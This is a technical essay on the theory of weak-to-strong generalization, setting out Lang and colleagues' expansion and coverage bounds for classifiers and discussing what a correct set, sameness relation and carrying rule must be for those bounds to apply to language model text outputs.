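# Stating expansion and coverage conditions when model outputs are sequences rather than labels

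## The expansion and coverage conditions for classifiers

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained on a weaker model's answers becomes more accurate than the weaker model. The weaker model is called the teacher and the stronger one the student. The teacher's answers, which the student's training treats as correct, are called pseudolabels. Pseudolabels cost far less than labels from human annotators. AI safety researchers are also interested in them because a weak model teaching a strong one is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In a large 2023 study, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on the outputs of weaker ones and found that the effect was widespread.

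Training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong, so a powerful enough student could in principle copy the teacher exactly and not improve on it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves that under certain conditions this cannot happen. The conditions concern how prompts (any inputs to the two models) with wrong or missing pseudolabels neighbour prompts with correct ones. The proofs are for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A language model writing a paragraph has no such list, so "the correct label" has no ready-made meaning. Any version of the conditions for text has to start from the classifier version.

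### A teacher that knows two words

Lang and colleagues use the running example of sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The teacher is a very crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". If the review contains neither word, the teacher abstains and gives no pseudolabel.

The teacher mislabels some reviews, such as one that calls a film "an incredible burden", which it labels positive, and it leaves most reviews unlabeled. A student can therefore do better than the teacher in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, the student is right on prompts where the teacher was wrong. In coverage expansion, the student does well on prompts where the teacher gave no answer, which were never included in training.

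Whether either happens depends on the student. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and uses only which words occur in a review. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else, which reproduces every pseudolabel without learning anything more about the reviews. When Lang and colleagues trained one, it matched the teacher exactly on the reviews with pseudolabels and labeled every other review negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. They then trained a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns each passage into a list of numbers, with passages of similar meaning close together. This student reached 81.8% accuracy from the same pseudolabels, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

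Earlier theory did not distinguish between these two students. Much of it treats wrong labels as random noise, but the two-word rule is deterministic. In the example, a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues reduces to 4α(1 − α) on the reviews with pseudolabels, where α is the teacher's error rate on those reviews. At α = 0.1 the bound is 0.36, far above the teacher's own error rate. The bound also counts every review without a pseudolabel as an error, which is worse than guessing.

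### The objects in the theorems

There are finitely many labels, and each prompt has exactly one true label. The teacher is a deterministic function that maps each prompt to one of these labels or to an abstention. It always gives the same response to the same prompt, so its mistakes do not average out over repeated queries.

A prompt is covered if the teacher gives it a pseudolabel and uncovered if the teacher abstains. Like the two-word rule, a language model can serve as the teacher if we discard its low-confidence answers.

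A region is a group of prompts that all share one true label. The simplest choice is one region per label, such as one for all negative reviews and another for all positive reviews, but a label's prompts can also be split into several regions. The theorems apply to each region separately because the teacher may be more accurate in some regions than in others.

Inside a region, the covered prompts divide into good prompts, which the teacher labelled correctly, and bad prompts, which it labelled wrongly. A negative review with the word "horrible" is a good prompt, and one with the word "incredible" is a bad prompt. The error rate α is the share of bad prompts among the region's covered prompts. It must lie strictly between 0 and 1/2, so the teacher must be right more often than wrong in every region where the theorems are applied, not just on average over all regions.

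The neighbourhood of a prompt is the set of prompts defined as close to it. Neighbourhoods only have to be symmetric, so if one review is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first. Lang and colleagues mention two natural choices, prompts within a fixed distance in some embedding and fluent paraphrases of a text. Any symmetric choice is valid, but the strength of the result depends on it. Wider neighbourhoods make it easier for sets of prompts to contain neighbours of one another, but harder for the student to give the same answer throughout each neighbourhood.

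Robustness measures that second quantity. It is defined using the probability that the student labels a random neighbour of a prompt differently from the prompt itself. The student is strictly robust at the prompt if this probability is zero, and η-robust if it is at most some tolerance η. The average-case version requires only that this probability, averaged over prompts, be at most some small γ. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts where the student fails to be η-robust is then at most γ/η. For example, if the average probability is 2% and the tolerance is 10%, the student can fail to be η-robust on at most a fifth of prompts.

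Expansion is the central condition. Take two sets of prompts, A and B. The pair (A, B) satisfies (c, q)-expansion if every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B has neighbours making up more than c times that share of A:

P(neighbours of U | A) > c × P(U | B), whenever P(U | B) > q.

Suppose c is 0.5 and q is 0.1. Any subset holding 40% of B must then have neighbours that fill more than 20% of A. Subsets holding 10% of B or less are exempt. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* that raising q exempts more sets and so permits a larger c, but that the theorems limit how large q can be.

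Lang and colleagues require expansion only of sets that the student class can generate, where the student class is all the classifiers the student could turn out to be. Requiring it of every subset of B would be needlessly strong, since some subsets are arbitrary collections that no student would single out. Each classifier in the class defines two sets within B, the prompts where it is wrong and robust and the prompts where it is right and robust. Depending on the theorem, one or both kinds must expand. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the student class, and the same data and neighbourhoods can expand for a linear classifier on SentenceBERT but fail to expand for one on word counts. Restricting the sets this way also makes it possible to estimate c from a finite sample.

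### The bound for covered prompts

The argument for pseudolabel correction starts from the good prompts, within a region, on which the student is right and robust. If expansion holds, these prompts have many neighbours among the bad prompts. Because the student is robust, it gives the same answer on those neighbours, and that answer is right because the whole region has one true label. The student is therefore right on a sizeable share of the bad prompts, where the teacher was wrong.

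Counting disagreements turns this into a bound. The student disagrees with the teacher wherever it corrects the teacher on a bad prompt and wherever it gets a good prompt wrong. If total disagreement is low and expansion implies that corrections make up a good part of it, the student can make few new mistakes on good prompts.

Write d for the share of covered prompts in the region on which student and teacher disagree, and n for the share on which the student is not strictly robust. The theorem for covered prompts (Theorem 4.1 in the paper) then bounds the student's true error on them:

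true error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + n × 2α/(1 − 2α).

The result has two preconditions. First, sets of good prompts on which a student is right and robust must satisfy (c, q)-expansion into the bad prompts, with q below ¾(1 − 2α). Second, the share of covered prompts on which the student either disagrees with the teacher or is not robust must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

Training minimises the term d, which can be measured without true labels. The middle term accounts for the teacher's errors. Without expansion it would be α, and d + α is the trivial bound that holds for any student. Expansion shrinks the middle term until it vanishes at c = 2/3, and above that value it becomes negative and offsets part of d. The last term accounts for non-robustness, and its multiplier on n rises steeply as the teacher gets worse, from 0.25 when α is 0.1 to 4 when α is 0.4.

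A perfect student disagrees with the teacher on exactly the bad prompts, so its d equals α. The bound is then below the teacher's error only if c exceeds 2/3. With weaker expansion, this form of the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement even for a student that makes no mistakes. The theorem also limits how closely a fully robust student can copy the teacher. The teacher's error is at most the student's true error plus d, so by the theorem such a student must disagree with the teacher on at least ¾cα of the covered prompts, or 12% when α = 0.2 and c = 0.8. A student that fits the pseudolabels more closely must give different answers to some neighbouring prompts.

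### The bound for uncovered prompts

On uncovered prompts there is no pseudolabel to disagree with, so the student's mistakes there have to show up elsewhere. Suppose the student is fully robust and wrong on a share w of the uncovered prompts in a region. By expansion, these have neighbours filling at least cw of the good prompts. The student repeats its wrong answer on them, the teacher is right, and the two disagree. The remaining uncovered prompts, on which the student is right, have neighbours filling at least c(1 − w) of the bad prompts. There the student is right, the teacher is wrong, and they disagree again. Adding the two, with good prompts weighted by 1 − α and bad prompts by α, gives

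d ≥ cw(1 − α) + c(1 − w)α,

and solving for w gives w ≤ (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)). The full theorem (Theorem 4.2) adds the exempted small sets and the non-robust prompts. With m for the share of uncovered prompts where the student is not robust,

true error on uncovered prompts ≤ m × (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) + max(q, (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))).

It requires that sets of robust mistakes on uncovered prompts expand into the good prompts, that sets of robust right answers on uncovered prompts expand into the bad prompts, and that d + m < c(1 − q − α).

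The theorem requires neighbours among the bad prompts because a good student is expected to disagree with the teacher sometimes, and the expansion into bad prompts makes it possible to subtract that expected disagreement. With α = 0.2, c = 0.8, d = 0.22, full robustness and a negligible q, the theorem gives an error of at most 0.125. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that needs only the expansion into good prompts, which gives about 0.34 with the same figures.

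The bound does not include the fraction of all prompts that the teacher covers. The teacher can abstain on nearly all prompts, as long as the uncovered ones have enough covered neighbours in their own region. The bound gives no guarantee for a region where the teacher never answers.

Blum and Mitchell analysed the strongest possible case, co-training, in 1998. Each input has two parts, such as the words on a web page and the links pointing to it. The teacher uses one part and the student uses the other, and the parts are statistically independent given the true label. Lang and colleagues show that this situation satisfies expansion with c = 1 and q = 0, and that every student is automatically robust. The error bound becomes (d − α)/(1 − 2α) on both covered and uncovered prompts, which is Blum and Mitchell's result. Real data will usually fall well short of this independence condition.

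Strict robustness fails if a single odd paraphrase changes the student's answer, so both theorems also have a version for students that are robust on average. This version requires robust expansion. A set of prompts may have a large neighbourhood only because of a few improbable links, and a student that is robust only on average could change its answer across those links. Robust expansion therefore measures the smallest set of neighbours that still accounts for a share 1 − η of the link weight, where the weight of a link is the product of the probabilities of its two prompts. The same bounds hold with robust expansion and η-robustness in place of ordinary expansion and strict robustness.

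### The earlier result on self-training

The idea of expansion predates this work. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied self-training, in which a new model learns from the pseudolabels of a previously trained one, in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Their main examples are images, and they define neighbourhoods using data augmentation, which makes small alterations to training images, such as crops or colour shifts. Two images are neighbours if some point lies within a small distance of an altered version of each.

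Their theorem has three ingredients. Within each class, every small set of images must have a neighbourhood at least c times as probable as the set itself. Between classes there must be separation: only a share μ of images may have an altered version that belongs to another class. And the training objective must reward consistency, meaning that the student gives an image and its altered versions the same label. If the teacher's error is below 1/3 in every class and the expansion factor exceeds 3, a student that minimises the objective satisfies

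true error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

For a teacher with 10% error in every class and a factor of 6, the bound is 4% plus 2.4μ.

The factor c here is on a different scale from the c in Lang and colleagues' later work. Wei and colleagues compare a set with its own neighbourhood, both as shares of one class, so values above 1 are normal. Lang and colleagues compare a share of one set with a share of another, and their c does not exceed 1 in practice.

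The later theorems do not list separation as a condition, but they account for it through their non-robustness terms. If many prompts have neighbours with a different true label, a student cannot be both correct and robust on them.

Other differences matter more for a teacher like the two-word rule. Wei and colleagues did not design their theorem for a teacher that abstains. It still applies if every abstention counts as an error, but then the teacher must cover at least two thirds of the prompts. Their objective also contains the expansion factor, which must therefore be known before training. Finally, their expansion condition requires sets of mistakes on bad prompts to reach enough good prompts, whereas the later correction theorem requires right answers on good prompts to reach enough bad ones.

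Wei and colleagues also stress that expansion is a property of the whole population of possible inputs. It normally fails on a training set, whose members are too far apart to be neighbours. They illustrated this with a generative network, where they could search all the images it can produce. Misclassified images had correctly classified images close by in that full range, but the nearest ones in a sample of 100,000 were much farther away.

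### The test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tried to measure expansion on real text, which earlier work had seldom attempted. They used the IMDb collection of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half positive and half negative. The teacher was the two-word rule, which labels a review by whichever of the two words occurs more often in it. It covered only 6% of the reviews, with negative reviews making up about 4% and positive ones 2%.

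Neighbours were paraphrases. A pretrained paraphrase model rewrote a covered review with both trigger words blocked, which produced an uncovered neighbour. GPT-4 then rephrased a sentence of the result to include the trigger word that fits the true sentiment. For example, a negative review about an "incredible" burden gets a neighbour about a "horrible" one, so a bad prompt has a good neighbour. The generated texts were not labelled by hand. Instead, a classifier trained on the true labels, with an error of 10.6%, was used to check whether they kept the original sentiment.

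The student was the linear classifier on SentenceBERT. The researchers trained it five times on random subsets of the covered reviews and took the smallest expansion value they found, a procedure they describe as a heuristic. The table gives their results, with errors from the worst of the five runs. Label 0 is negative and label 1 is positive.

| Reviews | Teacher's error α | Expansion c | Disagreement d on covered reviews | Bound | True error |
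|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0, covered | 0.11 | 0.848 (good to bad) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Label 1, covered | 0.33 | 0.497 (good to bad) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Label 0, uncovered | none given | 0.16 (to good), 0.98 (to bad) | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Label 1, uncovered | none given | 0.75 (to good), 0.55 (to bad) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

On covered negative reviews, the bound of 0.05 is below the teacher's error of 0.11, so the theory predicts correction, which does occur. On covered positive reviews, the bound of 0.37 is above the teacher's error of 0.33, so the theory does not predict correction, and the student's worst run is slightly worse than the teacher. On uncovered reviews, both bounds are clearly below 0.5, the error expected from guessing.

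The printed bounds come from tighter versions of the two theorems. For covered prompts the tighter formula is

true error ≤ (d − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αn)/(1 − 2c′α), with c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

The simpler formula of Theorem 4.1 gives 0.09 instead of 0.05 for label 0 and the same 0.37 for label 1, so both formulas lead to the same conclusion about correction. For uncovered prompts, the tighter version allows different expansion values into good and bad prompts. This is necessary for label 0 because its two values, 0.16 and 0.98, are so far apart.

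This agreement should be treated with some caution because Lang and colleagues, who aimed to show that expansion is present, left the non-robustness terms out of the printed values. For covered negative reviews, if the term is put back into the tighter formula, about a quarter of the reviews would have to be non-robust before the bound rose to the teacher's own error. For uncovered negative reviews, the precondition requires d + m to stay below 0.16 × 0.89, or about 0.14, and d alone is 0.12. The guarantee therefore no longer holds once the student is non-robust on more than about 2% of those reviews.

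The test is also small, with one dataset, one teacher and one neighbourhood, and the paper describes its experiments as "limited in scope". With 6% coverage, a set of 25,000 reviews contains roughly a hundred bad negative reviews and perhaps 165 bad positive ones, and the estimates of c for covered reviews come from groups of about that size. Some of the differences between student and teacher are also uncertain. Averaged over the five runs, the student was right on 69.1% of covered positive reviews, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the teacher on 67.1%, so the absence of correction for label 1 describes the worst run. For covered negative reviews, the average error is 4.5%, a little above the printed worst case of 0.04, so the second decimal is not very reliable.

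A version of the older self-training theorem, adapted to the covered prompts only, requires the expansion from bad to good prompts to exceed α/(1 − α). In the same data, the measured expansion for negative reviews was 0.17, above the required 0.12. For positive reviews it was 0.32, below the required 0.49, so the theorem does not apply to them. A different choice of neighbourhood might change this.

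### Later use of the conditions

A later measurement was less encouraging. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training...*, trained a student to outline cell nuclei in images of rat brain, using a general-purpose segmentation model's output as pseudolabels. To apply the theorem, they treated each image patch around a nucleus as a classification that was either right or wrong. They included the robustness term, and 15% of patches were non-robust. The teacher's error was 0.19, c was 0.43, and the student disagreed with the teacher on 0.17 of the patches.

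The resulting bound was 0.32, and the student's true error was 0.16. Bai and colleagues regard this as good agreement between theory and experiment, which is generous. The bound held, as it must if its conditions do, but it was too loose to be informative. The theorem did not predict that the student would correct the teacher, because 0.32 is well above the teacher's error of 0.19 and only a little below the trivial bound of 0.36. Dropping the robustness term would lower the bound to about 0.24, which is still above the teacher's error.

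Other papers use the framework without measuring c this way. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the two bounds to motivate a training method that lowers the teacher's error rate. *COSMOS* (2026) assumes a class-by-class form of expansion and robustness to justify learning from pseudolabels alone in federated learning, where many parties train models without pooling their data.

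Shin and colleagues come closest to language models. They suppose that some prompts contain an easy pattern, which both the teacher and the student can use, and some contain a hard pattern, which only the student can use. When a prompt contains both, the teacher labels it correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from it. Their theorem requires expansion from correctly labelled prompts with both patterns to wrongly labelled prompts with only the hard one. They tested the idea on 19 datasets, with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and linear classifiers on the internal representations of an 8-billion-parameter model as the students. The student's advantage generally grew with the share of prompts that their algorithm identified as having both patterns. The students' output on every dataset was a label.

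## What has to be defined before the conditions apply to text

The most direct way to apply these theorems to text is to treat every possible output text as a label. The formal set-up allows this. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and neither bound depends on the number of labels. But the other definitions then fit almost no real task.

### What fails when each text is a label

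All negative reviews share one true label, so thousands of them can form one region. But requests to summarise an article have a different right answer for each article, so each region shrinks to a single prompt. The teacher is either right or wrong on that prompt, so its error rate α in the region is either 0 or 1. The theorems require α to lie strictly between 0 and 1/2, so they don't apply to any of these regions. Relaxing that requirement would not help, because a bad prompt alone in its region has no good prompts from which a correct answer could spread. A version for text has to group prompts that have different answers, and choosing those groups is a separate task.

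A single prompt can also have many right answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. Correct solutions differ in approach, detail, wording, spacing and punctuation. If one reference solution were treated as the true label, nearly every other correct solution would count as an error and α would be close to 1.

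Exact matching also distorts the comparison between student and teacher. Two correct proofs that differ by a comma count as a disagreement, so the disagreement term in the bounds mostly measures differences in style. The student also counts as non-robust whenever it words its answers to two paraphrases of the same input differently, which raises the robustness terms.

Even with a better way of matching texts, it may be wrong to require the student to give neighbouring inputs the same answer. A film review and its paraphrase should get the same label, but two similar prompts can have different correct answers. Most embeddings would place "A train leaves at 14:10 and travels for 50 minutes. When does it arrive?" very close to the same question with a departure at 15:10. A student that gives both the same arrival time is wrong on at least one.

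A smaller problem is that the theorems assume a deterministic teacher, whereas language models usually sample their outputs. We can easily fix this by drawing one text per prompt and treating it as the teacher's only answer to that prompt.

### Four things to supply

A general form of the conditions needs four definitions in place of the single true label:

- A correct set for each prompt, containing all the output texts that count as correct.
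- A sameness relation for each prompt, which decides when two texts count as the same answer. It must never join a correct text to a wrong one.
- A neighbourhood for each prompt, symmetric as before.
- A carrying rule, which turns an answer to one prompt into an answer to a neighbouring prompt. It must turn every correct answer to the first prompt into a correct answer to the second.

For robustness, the student is then consistent between two neighbours if applying the carrying rule to its text for the first gives a text that counts as the same answer as its text for the second. In the train example, the carrying rule adds an hour to the arrival time, so a student that answers "15:00" to the first question and "at 4 p.m." to the second is consistent.

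The classifier version is the special case in which each correct set contains one label, two labels count as equivalent only if they are identical, and the carrying rule leaves the label unchanged. Requiring correct answers to carry over to correct answers then reduces to the old requirement that a region has one true label. With a more flexible carrying rule, a region can contain prompts with different answers.

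Lang and colleagues do not state this form, but it follows from the steps of their proof. The four requirements and the error identity derived from them below are not published theorems.

A checker, which can be a program, a model or a person, has to decide which texts are correct, because the training answers are not enough to define the correct set. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning when a prompt has several correct labels and the learner sees only one, chosen by a demonstrator. In one example with three labels, all but one of the candidate rules make label 1 correct for every prompt, together with either 2 or 3 depending on the prompt. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are correct for every prompt and 1 never is. A learner that sees the full correct set for a single prompt knows which kind of rule it faces, and can then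 answer every prompt correctly by always giving the same label. If it sees only demonstrations, and the demonstrator never shows label 1, no number of them is enough. Pseudolabels are an even worse source, since some of them are wrong.

A correct set is also not enough to explain weak-to-strong generalization. Joshi and colleagues define the correct set as all the texts that get full marks from an unknown reward function, which they assume belongs to a known, limited class. The number of demonstrations their learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of that class, however many correct texts each prompt has. But they prove only that the learner does almost as well as its demonstrator. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) allows imperfect demonstrators, but again guarantees only that the learner matches their performance. Under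 that guarantee, a student whose teacher is wrong on 20% of prompts could also be wrong on 20%. Proving that the student improves on its teacher requires a further condition, which here is expansion.

The choice of sameness relation lies between two extremes. Exact matching always meets the requirement, since a text cannot be both correct and wrong, but it treats every rewording as a different answer. The other extreme is to join all correct texts to one another and all wrong texts to one another. This removes every spurious disagreement, but it requires checking whether each output is correct, and anyone who can do that can measure the student's error directly. A useful relation joins many rewordings and is easier to apply than a correctness check. For instance, we can compare the final numbers in two outputs without knowing the right number.

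For uncovered prompts, the carrying rule must also take wrong answers to wrong answers, because the bound relies on the student repeating its mistakes on good prompts, where they show up as disagreements with the teacher. Suppose the right answer to a question is 42, and a neighbouring prompt asks for the same quantity to the nearest ten. A rule that rounds the answer correctly takes 42 to 40, but it also takes the wrong answer 43 to 40. This rule is therefore good enough for the argument about covered prompts but not for the argument about uncovered ones.

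### From a right answer to a disagreement

In Lang and colleagues' proof of pseudolabel correction, the student's right answer on a good prompt carries over to a neighbouring bad prompt, where the student must then disagree with the teacher. For text, each step of that argument needs one of the new definitions. For example, the good prompt could be the question about the 14:10 train, which both models answer correctly with "15:00". The bad prompt could be a paraphrase: "A train departs at ten past two in the afternoon on a 50-minute trip. When does it get in?" The teacher answers "2:50 p.m.", and the student answers "It gets in at 3 p.m."

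The student's "15:00" is in the good prompt's correct set. The bad prompt only rewords the good one, so the carrying rule leaves "15:00" unchanged, and it is correct for the bad prompt too. The student's response to the bad prompt, "It gets in at 3 p.m.", counts as the same answer as "15:00". Since the sameness relation never joins a correct text to a wrong one, that response must also be correct. The teacher's "2:50 p.m." is wrong, so for the same reason it cannot count as the same answer as the student's response, and the student therefore disagrees with the teacher.

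The argument uses the requirement on the sameness relation twice, first to show that the student is right and then to show that the disagreement counts. Under exact matching, the argument cannot be completed, because "15:00" and "It gets in at 3 p.m." are different strings, so the student looks inconsistent.

Expansion gives a lower bound on how often this case occurs. If the student is right and consistent on a share v of a region's good prompts, and v is above the exempt size q, then the neighbours of those prompts make up more than c × v of the bad prompts. So the student is right and the teacher wrong on more than α × c × v of all covered prompts in the region.

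### An identity for the student's error

The next step is to count disagreements, which works differently for text than for labels. On any covered prompt, each of the two models is right or wrong, and their texts either count as the same answer or do not. Under the sameness relation, a right answer and a wrong one never count as the same, which leaves six cases. The table gives each case's share of the covered prompts, with figures for an invented example.

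| Student | Teacher | Same answer? | Symbol | Exact matching | Looser sameness relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | none needed | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Right | Right | No | s | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Right | Wrong | No | R | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | Right | No | L | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | b | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | w | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Write D for the share of covered prompts on which the two texts count as different. Adding up the rows gives

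D = s + R + L + w,

α = R + b + w,

student's error = L + b + w.

Adding the first two lines gives s + 2R + L + b + 2w. Subtracting 2R, s and w leaves exactly the student's error, so

student's error = D + α − 2R − s − w.

Lang and colleagues' proof counts only the disagreements in R and L. With two labels, no other disagreements are possible, because two correct labels are identical and so are two wrong ones. With three or more labels, the two models can give different wrong labels, so w can be positive. But s can be positive only when a prompt has more than one correct output.

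Neither s nor w can be negative, so dropping them gives a valid upper bound:

student's error ≤ D + α − 2R.

The bound exceeds the true error by s + w. In the example, the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's is 0.10. Under exact matching, D is 0.83 and the bound is 0.83 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.73. With the looser sameness relation, s falls from 0.60 to 0.02, D falls to 0.25 and the bound falls to 0.15. The models and their texts are the same in both calculations, but only the second bound is low enough to show that the student has a lower error than the teacher.

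A relation that is too loose does more damage than one that is too strict. Suppose it wrongly joins the two models' texts on 6% of prompts where one is right and the other wrong. D drops from 0.25 to 0.19 and the bound drops to 0.09, below the true error of 0.10, so the bound is false. To repair it, we have to add back the share of prompts with wrong joins, which we must estimate with a checker.

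The bound also contains R, and nobody can measure R without knowing which answers are correct. Expansion supplies a minimum for it. Suppose the student is consistent on every good prompt it answers correctly, and write e for its error. The expansion argument then gives R ≥ αc′(1 − e), with c′ = c/(1 − α + cα) as in the tighter formula for film reviews. Substituting this into the bound and solving for e gives

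e ≤ (D − α(2c′ − 1))/(1 − 2αc′).

This is the tighter formula without its robustness term, and it now holds for texts. The invented example is compatible with an expansion value c of about 0.8, which makes c′ about 0.83. With the looser sameness relation, the formula gives 0.175, which is weaker than the 0.15 obtained from the actual R. It is still below the teacher's 0.20, so this still implies pseudolabel correction.

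With exact matching, the formula gives a value above 1, which does not restrict an error rate. The tighter theorem's precondition also fails, because even with negligible q and a fully robust student, it requires D to be at most 1 − α, or 0.80.

### Labelling each answer valid or invalid

Another way to get back to a fixed list of labels is to label pairs, each made up of a prompt and a possible response. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) do this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, labelling each pair as valid or as an error. The classifier theorems fit this set-up with little change. Each pair has one true label. All valid pairs can form one region and all invalid pairs another, so α can take values between 0 and 1/2. A pair's neighbours might be the same prompt with reworded responses. The teacher is a weak judge of answers, the student is a strong judge, and the theorems bound the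 strong judge's error.

That is a result about a judge, whereas the original question concerns a student that writes answers. Kalai and colleagues do connect the two, but in the wrong direction for this purpose. They test the judge on an even mix of valid responses from the training distribution and errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can act as this judge by accepting a response when its probability is above a set threshold. They prove that

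writer's error ≥ 2 × judge's error − (most valid responses for any prompt)/(fewest wrong responses for any prompt) − δ,

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted responses and the total that the training distribution gives them. Take questions about birthdays, with 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge's error is 0.20 and δ is 0.01, the writer's error is at least 0.38. If the judge makes no errors, the right-hand side is negative and the inequality gives no information about the writer. Expansion can show that a judge's error is low, but pseudolabel correction in a writer requires an upper bound on the writer's error, and this inequality provides only a lower one.

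Their analysis of arbitrary facts such as birthdays also assumes that each fact is written in only one way, for example as a day and month in a fixed format. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the problem a sameness relation has to solve.

A model can rank outputs accurately and still be unable to generate correct ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point once. They trained a language model with a billion parameters to rank a correct route above an incorrect one, scoring each route by how much more probable it had become since the start of training. The model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly on new networks, but when asked to produce routes, it generated no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

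They also prove that this can happen in general. A model can score every correct response above every wrong one by a fixed margin while its probability of writing a correct response grows by no more than a constant factor. If the margin equals the constant that scales the score, the factor is about 2.7. A model that started with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct response could learn to rank every correct response above every wrong one and still have less than a three-in-a-million chance of writing one.

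One could have a writer produce responses until the judge accepts one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a low average error does not make this safe. The judge's guarantee covers responses from its training distribution, and a writer that keeps revising rejected answers soon moves outside that distribution. Even without that shift, most accepted responses may be wrong. For example, if one response in 1,000 is correct, and the judge accepts all correct responses and 1% of wrong ones, only about 9% of the accepted responses are correct.

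Balcan and colleagues therefore also define a stronger kind of judge, which accepts no faulty solutions for most problems. If each problem has only a few approved solutions and training includes all of them, the number of training problems needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate judges. If a problem may have many approved solutions and training includes only one, chosen at random, the number of problems needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate judges. Even with this judge, the writer must produce correct answers often enough for one to be found. This is a condition on output coverage, and it does not follow from expansion among judged pairs.

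The gap between the error rates for judging and writing also varies with the task and the training, so there is no fixed conversion from one to the other. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust advantage for judging over writing on factual questions, but only within a certain range of training exposure to the facts. It cites other work in which writing appears to have the advantage.

### Treating each next token as a label

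Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. We can therefore treat each partial text as a prompt and the next token as its label. The list of labels is then finite again, and the output is text, so this avoids the gap between judge and writer.

Some theory already takes this form. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), a model is a function from a string to its next token, applied repeatedly, and the final token is the answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) goes further and reduces next-token prediction to a series of binary classification problems. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) prove that learning such a function need not take more examples as the output gets longer.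 They count an output as wrong if even one token differs from the target.

In these learning results, the correct token is whatever a target function would output next. This definition is sound for a mathematical model, but it again requires exact matching, so a correct proof in different words contains many "wrong" tokens. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) acknowledge this in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They focus on yes-or-no questions, where a single correct answer is natural, and suggest a more general loss for tasks such as proofs. The target function also generates the training texts in these results, so there are no wrong pseudolabels to correct.

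Ordinary text usually has no single correct next token. After "The train arrives", the writer could continue with "at", "in" or "shortly". *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that the more ambiguous the distribution of next tokens is, the harder it is for a model to learn. Ambiguity causes a further problem for expansion, which depends on whether the teacher's token was wrong or just one of several acceptable choices.

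Calling a token correct if at least one correct text continues from it is too generous. A text that begins with a wrong arrival time can still continue "no, that is a mistake" and give the right one, so almost every token would be correct and the teacher would hardly ever make an error. Calling a token wrong whenever the finished text is wrong is too strict, because it marks every harmless word in a wrong answer as an error.

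Token labels have a clear meaning in some narrower tasks. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a model to estimate whether each token of a response is factually consistent with a given document. The document provides a standard for correctness that free text lacks. However, the trained component only scores existing tokens and does not generate them, so it is again a judge. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such standard. *Token Cleaning* (2025) observes that a token's true label is often unknown and that fine-tuning usually treats every token of the response as a valid target.

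Even with an agreed definition, low error on single tokens would not ensure low error on whole texts. If a student made mistakes independently on 1% of tokens, 87% of its 200-token outputs would contain at least one. Once the student departs from the teacher's wording, it is also continuing a partial text that the teacher may never have written. That partial text has no pseudolabel in the training data, so when a student rewords its answers, most of the partial texts it continues are uncovered prompts.

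Other weak-to-strong theory measures loss, so it doesn't have to define a correct token. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) relates the student's improvement over the teacher to how far their predictions differ, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The truth can then be a distribution that gives several tokens a positive probability. The paper also notes that theory does not guarantee that the difference between the student's and teacher's predictions is related to accuracy. A student could lower its loss by predicting common phrasing better and still get more of the arrival times wrong.

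## Using the checked final answer as the label

Many tasks ask for a long response that ends in a short answer, such as a number. For these tasks we can use the final answer alone as the label, so the label of a two-page solution may be just "42". A program extracts this answer from the response and compares it with a reference answer.

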